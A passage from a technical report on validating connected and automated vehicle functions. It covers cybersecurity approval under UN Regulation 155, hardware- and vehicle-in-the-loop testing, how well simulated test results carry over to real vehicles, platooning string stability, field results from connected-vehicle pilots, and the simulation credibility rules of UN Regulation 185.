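UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle type. It has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, but the United States does not use this approval system. The manufacturer must show that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including at its suppliers. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, put protective measures in place and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" to check whether they work. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report at least once a year.

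An annex lists threats that the assessment must consider, including impersonated V2X messages and one attacker posing as many vehicles. It calls for the vehicle to counter impersonation by verifying that messages are authentic and unaltered. False messages from a certified car pass that check, so a manufacturer that relies on V2X for braking needs further measures and evidence that they work.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes an engineering process that manufacturers commonly use to meet the regulation. Engineers identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. They then decide how to treat the risk and test the result. Simulation is well suited to rating harm. For example, the matched trials described above can show whether an invented vehicle causes a gentle slowdown or a rear-end collision. Feasibility depends on the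 expertise, time, equipment and access an attacker needs, which engineers have to learn from real units.

Neither document sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate or a required simulator. The manufacturer has to propose and justify such limits, so its safety argument includes assumptions about how common attacks are. The regulation applies to vehicles, not to roadside units or certificate authorities. If a roadside unit reports the hidden car, the approval of the approaching car covers how that car handles the message, while the road operator is responsible for the unit's security.

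## Repeating simulated tests with hardware, real vehicles and test tracks

A simulated result is more convincing if it still holds after real equipment replaces some of the models. Testers usually replace the radio unit first, then the driving computer, then the vehicle, and finish with a full test on a track. Each step costs more per run than the one before, so it covers fewer scenarios. The most useful scenarios to repeat are those close to the limit, such as the approach in which the first message arrives 24 m before the crossing point.

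| Step | What becomes real | What stays simulated or staged | What the step can reveal at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio unit | Receiver, signature check, message queue | Signal path, both cars, sensors | Whether the unit passes the warning on in time when the channel is crowded |
| Driving computer | Computing speed, links between computers | Signal path, sensor data, vehicle | How long the decision to brake takes under load |
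| Vehicle with virtual traffic | Brakes, steering, in-vehicle network | The crossing car and often its messages | How far the car travels between the command and the stop |
| Full track test | The truck, the signal path, the sensors' view | Other traffic, the timing of the encounter | Whether the warning arrives and the car stops |

Replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time, makes errors easier to locate. If the car stops in time with a simulated radio but not with a real one, the cause is probably the radio unit or its connection to the simulator. A team that goes straight to the track may learn only that the car failed to stop, and then have to search the whole system for the cause.

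### The radio unit and the driving computer

Few test sites have enough equipped cars to fill a radio channel. *Real-Time Hardware-In-the-Loop Emulation Framework for DSRC-based Connected Vehicle Applications* (Shah, Valiente and colleagues, 2019) solves this by using real Wi-Fi-based radios to send the messages of up to 1,000 simulated vehicles. The vehicles' paths come from SUMO or recorded drives. A program calculates in real time when each vehicle would transmit and which messages would collide, and the car under test receives the surviving messages over the air.

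The program ran about 100 times as fast as ns-3, which is too slow for a test with real radios. The team compared the two in 18 combinations of road layout, number of vehicles and signal-loss model. In 17 of them, the average share of time the channel was busy differed by less than 6 percentage points. In the other, a straight road with 100 vehicles, the average was 46% in the program and 29% in ns-3. The team did not compare the program's results with measurements from real roads.

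A tester can use such a system to find out whether a real radio unit still delivers the crossing car's message promptly when hundreds of other messages need checking. But a formula still determines whether the signal gets past the truck, and the simulated vehicles follow fixed paths.

*From Code to Road* (Wu, Kirchner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to move the same driving software through three stages. The software first runs on the same machine as the simulation. It then moves to a separate computer connected by Ethernet, which exposes communication delays and differences in how the two machines execute the program. Finally, it controls a real car. The team's simulation computer has 64 processor cores and six graphics processors, while the computer standing in for the car's has 16 cores and one graphics processor. Software may therefore run too slowly on the second computer even if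 it was fast enough on the first.

In a lockstep simulation, the simulated clock stops until the driving software finishes each step, so the time the computer takes to decide to brake does not affect the result. Wu and colleagues run CARLA this way while they develop an algorithm. To measure the delay, a tester has to let the simulated clock run freely.

### A real car in virtual traffic

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car can fail to brake for a virtual crossing car without hitting anything. Wu and colleagues removed the wheels of a Volkswagen ID. Buzz and connected its axles to a bench that imitates rolling resistance and the forces on the steering. Quan, Xia and colleagues linked a car on a test site to CARLA and SUMO through one radio unit in the car and another at the roadside (*Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation*, 2026). Cui,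 Fang and colleagues combined several real cars with virtual ones on a larger site with 14 equipped vehicles (*VP-AutoTest*, 2025).

| Platform | Use of V2X radio | Measured results | Left for later or not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None | Driving commands every 20 ms; average distance from the lane centre under 5 cm | Comparison with road driving |
| Quan and colleagues | Carries the car's position and the simulator's commands | Link delay under 50 ms; position errors of 0.8 to 3.6 cm | Message loss, varying delays, emergency braking |
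| Cui and colleagues | Carries messages between real cars | Correlation of 0.985 to 0.993 with road tests | Radio links to virtual cars |

These figures measure different things. The 5 cm on the bench is how closely the simulated copy of the car followed its lane. It shows that the steering loop works, but not that the bench behaves like a road. To test how the car brakes on wet asphalt, a tester also has to program the bench with the right forces, because the bench test doesn't involve the tyres.

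The position errors that Quan and colleagues report are the differences in position between the real car and its copy in CARLA, at eight moments one second apart. The car sends its state ten times a second, and between updates the software predicts its motion by assuming constant speed and turn rate. At 50 km/h, a delay of 50 ms would leave the copy 0.7 m behind the car without this prediction. With it, the error is about 7 cm even if the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the latest state is 150 ms old.

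The platform also lets people at other sites drive virtual cars in the same scene through a cloud server, which raises the delay to 100–300 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels up to 4.2 m in that time. That delay may be acceptable when testing how the car reacts to a sudden lane change, but it could reverse the test result in a scenario where the car stops 1 m short.

### Real radios and virtual trucks

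A test can include real radio units without testing V2X. In the platform of Quan and colleagues, the radios connect the car to the simulator without a cable. If they lose a message, the copy of the car in CARLA drifts, but no safety function misses a warning. The team found almost no losses. A test platform needs a link this reliable, but the result is little evidence of how good reception would be at a junction.

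In *VP-AutoTest*, real cars communicate with one another by radio, but messages between real and virtual cars pass through a database server. In a test with three real and three virtual cars, only three of the 15 pairs of cars are linked by radio. If the crossing car at the junction is virtual, its messages are therefore lost behind the truck only if someone programs the losses.

Sending the virtual crossing car's messages from a roadside unit does not by itself reproduce how a truck would block them. A virtual truck does not block a real signal, and a real truck blocks it only if the truck is between the transmitter and the receiver. The tester can put a real transmitter where the crossing car would be, or discard messages according to a record of which ones got past a real truck.

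Bolovinou and colleagues use a car whose radio unit supports both Wi-Fi-based and cellular V2X. The same software modules can run unchanged on the real car or in the CARLA copy of the test site, so a difference between the real and simulated results cannot come from different versions of the software. The car's satellite positioning can be accurate to a few centimetres, so the tester can judge other position estimates against it.

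Adding real cars has exposed a problem that simulation missed. Cui and colleagues tested a method by which six cars agree on the order in which they cross a junction. It had worked well in simulation, but with three real cars, one of them suddenly stopped in the middle of the junction after about four seconds. Another real car had slowed more gently than its simulated counterpart, to keep its passengers comfortable, which triggered the first car's emergency response. All six cars got through safely, but a car behind the one that stopped might have hit it.

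Such a problem could go unnoticed despite the same platform's high correlations with road tests. Before calculating these correlations, the team used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one recording until it lines up with the other. This works for comparing the general shape of two drives, but it removes much of the effect of reacting late. A car that brakes 0.3 s too late can therefore have almost the same correlation as one that brakes on time. The combined tests also showed more oscillation than the road tests, which the team attributes mainly to delays in the platform and simplified models of the virtual cars.

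### The full track test

On a track, the tester can park a real truck at the corner and use a soft target as the crossing car. *VP-AutoTest* includes a remotely driven platform with a foam body for such dangerous encounters. If the target carries a V2X radio at a realistic height, the test covers everything from the sender's positioning to the receiver's brakes.

A track test still omits some conditions found on public roads. The radio channel is usually quiet, the road is dry unless testers wet it, and the crossing car moves when the test equipment triggers it. Positioning also tends to work better on an open site than between tall buildings. Testers can add some of the missing conditions, for example by transmitting messages from simulated vehicles to fill the channel.

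Time is the main limit on the number of physical test runs. In the pedestrian tests described next, about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, a team could do 50 runs a day once the equipment was set up. It would take six days to complete 300 runs without a failure, which is enough to show a failure rate below 1%, and 60 days to complete the 3,000 needed to show a rate below 0.1%.

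### A pedestrian test in simulation and on a track

Few experiments have taken the same scenarios from simulation to a full-size car and published every result. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes one that did. An automated car turned right at a junction on a test site in California while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, paused partway and then continued. The simulator contained a detailed 3D copy of the site, and the same driving software, Apollo, controlled both the simulated and the real car.

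A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A case counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so this limit leaves only 0.4 m between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

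The team selected seven cases for the track and ran each of them two to five times.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe cases and 93.3% of safe cases transferred to the track. These percentages are actually of runs rather than cases (5 of 8 unsafe and 14 of 15 safe). The exact 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 91% for unsafe runs and 68% to 99.8% for safe runs. These intervals are too narrow because the calculation assumes that repeated runs of the same case are independent, and only two unsafe cases were tested on the track.

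The simulated results were still useful for choosing which dangerous scenarios to try on a track. Of the six unsafe track runs, five were among the eight runs of the two cases that had been unsafe in simulation. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, the chance of at least five of the six falling among those eight runs would be about 0.9%, again assuming independent runs.

The exact outcome was much less predictable. In one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian was 4.8 m in simulation but ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five track runs. Part of the variation came from the test equipment. The dummy's platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. The team also left out one group of simulated failures because the equipment could not easily reproduce them.

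To separate such differences from errors in the simulator, the team re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings measured on the track. They then measured the largest deviation between two drives, counting 1 m or 1 s as one unit. The simulated drives differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units on average, and from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not reproduce the effect of a slight slope. The team concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

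Recordings from the car suggest why the six runs were unsafe. In the only collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going first. A simulation with perfect detection could have exposed the switching but not the detection failure.

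These results come from one pedestrian scenario, one car and a January 2019 version of Apollo. The car had no V2X function, so they don't show how well a simulated warning predicts a real one.

### False confidence and false alarms

If the model lets the signal pass through the truck at the junction, the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which creates false confidence. Modelling the truck as a building may block the signal for too long and cause a false alarm.

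The pedestrian tests contain one clear example of false confidence, a case in which the simulated car stayed 5.9 m from the pedestrian but the real car came within 1.9 m. The two cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, one in two of four runs and the other in three of four. The three safe runs don't make the simulated failures false alarms, because both hazards were real but did not appear every time. If the team had run each case only once on the track, there would have been a one in eight chance (2/4 × 1/4) that both looked safe, and the team might have dismissed two real failures.

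False confidence can account for most real failures even if it affects only a small share of safe results, because safe results are so common. Suppose that 2% of all cases are unsafe in simulation, and apply the rates from the track:

unsafe in simulation and on the track: 2% × 5/8 ≈ 1.3%

safe in simulation but unsafe on the track: 98% × 1/15 ≈ 6.5%

On these figures, more than four out of five real failures would come from cases that had passed in simulation. This probably overstates the problem, because the team chose safe cases that were close to unsafe ones. None of the five runs of clearly safe cases was unsafe, but with so few runs the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A tester who wants to estimate how often simulation wrongly passes a case therefore has to repeat a random sample of passes on the track, as well as the failures.

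A stricter limit in simulation reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms. If the simulated car had to stay 5.9 m away instead of 2.5 m, the case with the unexpected near miss would have failed in simulation too. But so would three other cases, and the number of safe track runs with an unsafe simulated result would rise from 3 to 15. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of disagreement and saying which one a method is meant to reduce. For a braking function, false confidence is usually worse because a missed failure can kill people, whereas a false alarm takes up engineering time.

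Other comparisons have found similar disagreements. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies where failures found in simulation carried over only partly to a physical vehicle, and others where two simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. The simple and detailed simulators compared earlier in this report rarely agreed on failures. Some researchers now combine the predictions of several simulators. This can expose a weakness in one simulator, but not an error that they share.

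Much of the physical evidence also comes from small model cars, which are cheap to crash and have real cameras, motors and delays. But a car weighing a few kilograms does not brake like one weighing two tonnes, and its lower antenna would receive a different signal behind a truck.

### What 235 studies measured

Of the 235 studies in the survey that Lambertenghi and colleagues published in October 2026, 132 measure the reality gap. Of these, 56 only measure it and 76 also try to reduce it. The other 103 studies try to reduce the gap without measuring it as an aim of its own.

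A study has to follow a difference between the simulator and the road through several stages to connect it with a wrong test result. For example, a simulated camera image may be too clear, so the software detects the crossing car earlier, brakes earlier and passes a test that it would fail on the road. The survey sorts the measurements into four families that roughly match these stages: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four.

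Measuring several stages does not prove that one caused the next, and the survey could not determine how many studies trace a difference through to a pass or fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for collections of paired simulated and real runs that report all four combinations of simulated and real pass or fail results, with separate figures for cases near the limit. The pedestrian tests are a small example of such a collection.

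Only three of the 235 studies in the survey examine V2X or communication inside the vehicle, and the survey records a direct comparison between simulation and reality for just one of them. Every awareness message depends on the vehicle's positioning. Seven studies include it, but none has it as its main subject. The survey found few V2X studies partly because it covered only reviewed publications since 2018 that mention automated driving, testing and simulation in their titles, abstracts or keywords. A comparison of radio models could easily fall outside that search.

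Using real equipment is more common. Among the studies that try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, 28 use a real vehicle on a road or track with simulated surroundings, and four use a vehicle on a test bench. But Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that physical equipment provides evidence only about the parts and conditions that a study compares. If the car's brakes are real but its messages arrive through a perfect link, the test supports a claim about braking but not one about V2X.

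### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

If real approaches are expensive and simulated ones are cheap, the tester can use the simulation to make better use of the real results. *Sim2Val* does this with a statistical technique called control variates. The tester repeats each of n real tests in simulation to form pairs, and then runs k further simulated tests. The estimate for the real average is

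real average − β × (simulated average of the pairs − simulated average of the further tests),

where β expresses how strongly the real result changes with the simulated one.

Suppose that a tester drives 20 approaches to the junction on a track and simulates each with the same speed and truck position. On average, the real car stops 12 m before the crossing point and the simulated car 14 m before it. Another 1,000 simulated approaches give an average of 15 m. The 20 approaches were evidently a little harder than usual, by 1 m in simulation. If β is 1, the corrected estimate for the real car is

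12 − 1 × (14 − 15) = 13 m.

The simulated car stops 2 m too early in the paired runs, but this does not distort the estimate, because the same error affects both simulated averages and cancels out. A simulator with a constant error can therefore still be useful, as long as it correctly shows which approaches are harder than others.

The correlation ρ between the real and simulated results measures how well it does so. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is

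(variance of real results / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)).

As the number of further simulations grows, the factor in the second bracket approaches 1 − ρ². If ρ² is 0.57, the variance can fall to 43% of what the real tests alone would give. With 20 real and 1,000 further simulated approaches, it falls to 44%, so more simulation would hardly help. The confidence interval is then about a third narrower than with the real tests alone, and the 20 real approaches give the same precision as 45 would without simulation.

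The number of simulations matters more when the correlation is higher. In the study of 138 real junction events mentioned earlier, the correlation was 0.995, and adding 781 simulated events reduced the variance of the average closest distance by 82.9%. Because k/(n + k) was 0.85, even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%. With unlimited simulation, the same correlation of 0.995 could have reduced it by 99%.

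The technique is of little use when the simulator predicts poorly. *Sim2Val* also tested a four-legged robot, comparing its real and simulated errors in following a commanded speed. The correlation was 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6% overall.

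### Why the paired real tests are still needed

Without real tests, the tester does not know the simulator's constant error or the correlation between simulated and real results. With only a few real tests, the estimate of the correlation is uncertain. If 20 pairs give a ρ² of 0.57, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.80, so the variance may fall to anywhere between 20% and 78% of its original value. The correlation may also change with a new version of the braking software or a different type of radio.

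Each simulated test has to match its real counterpart in whatever determines the result. At the junction, this means recording the cars' speeds, the truck's position and the antenna heights in the real test, and using the same values in simulation. If the simulator draws message losses at random, the real warning may arrive at 25 m and the simulated one at 50 m, and the correlation between real and simulated results will be low even if the braking model is accurate.

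The calculation also assumes that the real and simulated tests are random samples of the same conditions. The seven pedestrian cases are not a random sample, because Fremont and colleagues selected them by how close they came to failure. A tester who uses the track both to confirm failures and to estimate averages needs a separate random sample for the averages, or a correction for how often each type of case occurs.

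*Sim2Val* estimates averages and lists rare, severe outcomes as a subject for further work. If none of the 20 real approaches ends in a crash, the real crash results have no variation for the simulation to explain, so the upper bound on the crash rate stays at 14% however many simulated approaches the tester adds. The tester could also know precisely that the average stopping distance is 13 m without knowing that the truck blocks every message in one approach out of 200.

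## Platooning and collision warnings in simulation and on the road

Paired real and simulated tests are rare for V2X functions, but automated close following and collision warnings have long enough field records for a rougher comparison. Collision warnings leave the braking to the driver. For close following, ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a set time gap to the car ahead. Cooperative cruise control adds radio messages from the cars in front, and a platoon also has a leader that sets rules for the whole group.

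### When a braking disturbance grows

If the first car in a line slows by 5 km/h and then speeds up again, the second car may slow by 4 km/h or by 6. The line is string-stable if such disturbances do not grow from car to car. Engineers calculate the gain G, the size of a car's speed swing divided by that of the car ahead, and require

G(ω) ≤ 1 at every frequency ω,

where ω is 2π divided by the duration of one full swing in seconds.

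Suppose that a following car aims for an acceleration of (v_ahead − v)/h, which would hold its time gap at h, and that its sensors, computers, engine and brakes reach this target with a combined lag τ. The gain is then

G(ω) = 1 / √[(1 − hτω²)² + h²ω²],

which stays at or below 1 at every frequency only if h ≥ 2τ.

With a gap of 0.6 s, the lag can therefore be at most 0.3 s. With a lag of 0.2 s, a speed swing lasting 5.4 s shrinks by 8% per car, so a 5 km/h swing by the leader falls to 3.6 km/h at the fourth follower. With a lag of 0.5 s, the same swing grows by 9% per car and reaches 7.1 km/h there.

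If a simulator leaves out the lag, the formula gives a stable line at any gap. Radio messages help real cars because a follower can learn of a planned change in speed before it happens, which makes up for some of the lag. If the messages stop, the follower has only its own sensors, and the same 0.6 s gap may be too short.

### The PATH tests

Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover tested these effects on four production cars at California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. They reported in 2014 that lines of cars using the manufacturer's ordinary adaptive cruise control amplified the speed changes of the cars ahead, while the same cars followed smoothly and stably with cooperative control.

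Milanés and Shladover also programmed the cars to follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers had widely used to simulate adaptive cruise control. With this formula, the cars did not perceptibly follow the speed changes of the car ahead. Simulations based on it had therefore represented a system that behaved differently from the one on sale. Milanés and Shladover fitted new models to the measured responses so that later simulations could include the instability.

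### Five cars at up to 60 mph

In *CARMA Testing and Evaluation of Research Mobility Applications*, Tiernan, Bujanovic and colleagues (2019) tested five identical Cadillacs on a 7.2 km track in Maryland. An early version of the CARMA software controlled the speed while drivers steered. Each follower received messages from all the cars ahead and gave priority to the farthest one it could safely follow. That car's messages included its commanded speed, so the follower could react before the car directly in front slowed down.

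The platoon drove at up to 60 mph (97 km/h). At the shortest setting, the gap was 0.6 s at 45 mph (72 km/h) and 0.66 s at 60 mph. The gap was longer at 60 mph because the software kept a constant time between front bumpers, and a car takes less time to cover its own length at higher speed. The summary of the results instead lists 0.6 s at 60 mph.

The next table compares this platoon with an earlier cooperative cruise control system on the same cars while the leader changed speed between 45 and 60 mph.

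| | Earlier system, 2016 | Platoon, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Target gap | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Error in the gap | −0.9 to +0.7 s | −0.2 to +0.25 s |
| Error in speed | −8 to +5 km/h | Under 0.8 km/h |

The improvement is clear, although the range for the platoon seems slightly too narrow. Elsewhere, Tiernan and colleagues report gaps close to 1.4 s after the leader slowed.

The tests also revealed details that a simple vehicle model would omit:

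- **Engine and brakes.** The 2016 system often switched between driving and slowing the wheels two or three times a second, and passengers felt the jolts. Tiernan and colleagues suspect that this contributed to string instability, because the followers needed time to respond to each jolt. A simulated car that simply adopts the requested acceleration would not show the problem.
- **Positioning.** Gaps calculated from satellite positions were up to 2 m longer than those measured by radar. At 72 km/h, a gap of 0.6 s is only 12 m.
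- **Large speed changes.** When the leader slowed from 55 to 5 mph, the followers slowed sooner than it did, and the first gap grew to about 70 m. This was safe, but it used up road space that platooning is supposed to save.
- **Merging.** A car joining from the next lane often tried to follow the wrong member of the platoon. The team did not get this manoeuvre to work reliably on the track, though it later succeeded in a demonstration on a motorway.

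Ma, Leslie and colleagues also report string stability in experiments with five cars, including during cooperative merging. But five cars are too few to rule out a disturbance that grows slowly from car to car. If each follower amplified it by 3%, the fourth follower's swing would be only 13% larger than the leader's, which is easy to miss among other variations, but the twentieth follower's would be 81% larger.

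String stability does not guarantee that the cars can stop in an emergency. At 60 mph, the 0.66 s gap is about 18 m. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the follower avoids a collision as long as it starts braking within 0.66 s of the car ahead. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 12 m more to stop and has to start within about 0.2 s. The five Cadillacs had similar brakes, but braking ability varies among the cars and trucks on a public road.

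### Traffic gains predicted from simulation

Tiernan and colleagues do not compare their track runs with simulations of the same runs, so their tests do not show how well a model would have predicted what the cars did. The same gap remains in more recent work. FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) reports simulations in which platooning, merging and coordinated speeds raised traffic flow by up to 28% overall and 80% at bottlenecks, and cut travel times by up to 35%.

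The accompanying track tests used up to five vehicles, and the main scenario had three, travelling at no more than 35 mph (56 km/h). The vehicles joined a platoon from the front or the rear and adjusted their speed on command. A test with three vehicles on an oval track cannot show whether platooning would let a busy motorway carry 28% more traffic. FHWA lists better lane keeping and the ability to detect and avoid objects as improvements still to be made. If future platoons leave longer gaps because of such limitations, traffic flow will improve less than the simulations predict.

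### Modelled crash reductions

The predictions for collision warnings are even larger. In 2014, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimated that two V2V warnings could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save up to 1,083 lives a year once the whole fleet had the technology. One warning alerts drivers to crossing traffic at a junction, as in the example of the hidden car, and the other to oncoming traffic during a left turn.

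Such estimates combine how often a dangerous situation arises with how often it ends in a crash:

share of crashes avoided = 1 − (E_with / E_without) × (P_with / P_without)

E is how often the situation occurs and P is the probability that it leads to a crash, each with and without warnings. If warnings halve P and leave E unchanged, they prevent 50% of the crashes. If drivers also become less careful and get into the situation 20% more often, the warnings prevent 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 40% of the crashes.

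Measuring P directly would require many crashes, so analysts estimate it with simulations based on drivers' reaction times and braking. The inputs for one such set of simulations, described in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Nodine, Stevens and colleagues, 2015), came from driving simulators, a field test in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and other experiments. Using field-test data makes the inputs more realistic, but the same test cannot then serve as an independent check on the predicted number of crashes.

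### Warnings in Ann Arbor, Tampa and Wyoming

The Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre that had not developed the technology, evaluated several large deployments. *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications* (Lam, Chupp and colleagues, 2022) covers Tampa, Florida. *Limited Analysis of the Wyoming Department of Transportation Connected Vehicle Pilot* (Chupp, Lam and Najm, 2022) covers a Wyoming motorway with heavy truck traffic.

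| | Ann Arbor, 2012–13 | Tampa, 2019–20 | Wyoming, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped vehicles | About 2,800 | About 800 | 327 |
| Warnings | 2,384 urgent ones reviewed | 8,073 | 490 of a collision ahead |
| False warnings of a collision ahead | About two-thirds | 67% | 33% |
| False warnings of crossing traffic | 61%, later 6% | 79% | Function not used |
| Comparison of drivers' responses with and without warnings | Not part of the evaluation's goals | Yes | No |
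| Effect on crashes | Estimated separately by simulation | None detectable | Not estimated |

The shares of false warnings in Wyoming and Tampa are not fully comparable. In Wyoming, a warning counted as valid if the equipped vehicle was approaching the other vehicle, at any distance. The Tampa figures cover only warnings with recorded vehicle positions.

Many false warnings came from errors in relative position. In Ann Arbor, the vehicle ahead was in the driver's path in only 10% of warnings about stopped vehicles, compared with 40% of warnings about moving ones. Nodine and colleagues attribute the difference to the system warning of stopped vehicles from farther away, where it could not determine their lane as accurately. The junction warning initially reacted to vehicles on motorway ramps and bridges. A software change during the trial cut its false warnings from 61% to 6%, but another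 22% were for situations that a driver would not see as a threat, such as turning right when the other car was coming from the right.

A simulation with exact positions on a flat map would not produce the lane errors or the false warnings from bridges. Tampa had similar problems years later, and Lam and colleagues recommend accounting for differences in height and direction. The NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot's *CV Safety Apps* suggests that curved roads and junctions where roads don't meet at right angles may need new tests for false warnings.

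### How drivers responded

The Tampa test was the strongest of the three. The equipment ran either in active mode, where drivers saw the warnings, or in silent mode, where it only recorded when it would have warned them. The evaluators compared drivers' braking in similar situations between the two modes.

For warnings of a collision ahead, the evaluators matched 36 cases in which the warning was silent with 27 in which it was active. They found no statistically significant difference in reaction time, braking force or remaining distance, so they set P_with / P_without to one, meaning no effect. But with so few cases, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference were about 0.7 standard deviations. If reaction times have a standard deviation of 0.5 s, the comparison would miss an average reduction of 0.2 s about two times in three.

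Drivers' responses also did not differ significantly between 232 silent and 352 active warnings about excessive speed on a motorway exit, and this result is harder to attribute to a small sample. In a survey reported in USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024), 79% of drivers called this warning helpful. Many of the drivers were volunteers who used the exit on their way to work, so they may already have known when to slow down.

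The junction warning is the most relevant to the hidden car, but it produced only 28 useful cases in Tampa. Only two active cases could be matched with silent ones, too few to draw any conclusion about the warning's effect.

A driver who brakes after a warning may have been about to brake anyway. In Wyoming, 30% of valid warnings of a collision ahead were followed within 10 s by the vehicle no longer closing in. USDOT also reports that drivers slowed within 3 s in 85% of cases. The equipped vehicles had no period without warnings, so Chupp and colleagues could not determine how much of this response the warnings caused.

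New York had the most favourable behavioural results. USDOT's *New York City CV Pilot Deployment Results and Transition Plan* (2022) describes a deployment with 3,000 city vehicles and 470 roadside units. According to the 2024 briefing, warnings reduced red-light running by 41% and unsafe lane changes by 46%. These are large reductions in behaviour that can cause crashes, but the briefing lists no measured reduction in crashes. It presents the figures as selected benefits and gives neither the number of cases nor the uncertainty.

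The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports more than 22,000 warnings in a later phase of the Tampa project and concludes that the technology can save lives. The number of warnings alone is not evidence of a safety effect. That conclusion would need evidence that the warnings were correct and that drivers responded to them.

### Too few crashes to count

Roughly 4% of American cars are involved in a police-reported crash each year, which would be about 110 of the 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor. A V2V warning could help only if the other vehicle also had a radio. If that were true in 2% of the crashes, there would be about two relevant crashes a year. Even without warnings, about one year in seven would have no such crashes, so a year without any would be weak evidence that the warnings work.

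To have an 80% chance of detecting that warnings halve the number of crashes, evaluators would need a comparison group with about 47 relevant crashes. At two a year, reaching that number would take more than 20 years, and the group with warnings would have to drive just as much. Doubling the number of equipped vehicles in the same city would roughly quadruple the number of relevant crashes.

In Tampa, equipped vehicles were in contact with other equipped vehicles for an average of 87 minutes during the deployment, and about 500 vehicles never received a warning. NHTSA's estimate is for a country where every vehicle is equipped, so the Tampa deployment, in which no effect was detected, neither refutes nor supports it.

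### Drivers and equipment that differ from the model

The predicted benefit also depends on the driver's reaction time. Suppose the car approaching the junction receives its warning 30 m before the crossing point. An automated system that reacts in 0.5 s stops the car after 23 m. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react travels 21 m before braking and reaches the crossing point at about 33 km/h. A driver who has learned from false warnings to wait and look may take even longer.

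Equipment problems can reduce the benefit before the driver is involved. On Wyoming's trucks, the trailers blocked signals from antennas on the cab roof until the team moved the antennas to the side mirrors. In New York, tall buildings disrupted satellite positioning. The standard required vehicles to stop transmitting when they lost their position, so the suppliers had to add other ways of estimating it. In Tampa, an amateur radio operator's signal made the channel appear busy and slowed data uploads by up to 50%.

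The Wyoming connected vehicle pilot was analysed both in simulation and in the field, but the two results are not directly comparable. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Wyoming Connected Vehicle Pilot Program* (Ahmed, Gaweesh and Khoda Bakhshi, 2022) found that surrogate safety measures improved in simulated traffic with various shares of equipped vehicles. The field analysis found that all traffic on the motorway was about 1 m/s faster in early 2022 than in early 2017. Because only 327 vehicles were equipped and the measurements were five years apart, this change is almost no evidence of what the warnings did.

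Testers could make a matched comparison without waiting for crashes. They could simulate Tampa with the actual 800 vehicles, routes and positioning errors, then compare the predicted number of warnings, share of false warnings and driver braking with the recorded figures. If the model predicted far more valid warnings than the vehicles received, its estimate of prevented crashes would probably also be too high.

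## Showing regulators that a simulation can be relied on

In Europe and many other countries, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before selling a new type of vehicle. The authority cannot repeat thousands of simulated approaches on a track, so the carmaker has to document why the authority should trust the simulator. These documented reasons are called the simulation's credibility.

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on automated driving. Both apply to systems that do all the driving while they are active. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet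 credibility criteria.

### The legal status of the two regulations

Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In early December 2026 the regulation is still legally a draft, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and issued a notification dated 30 July, which gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force immediately. UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

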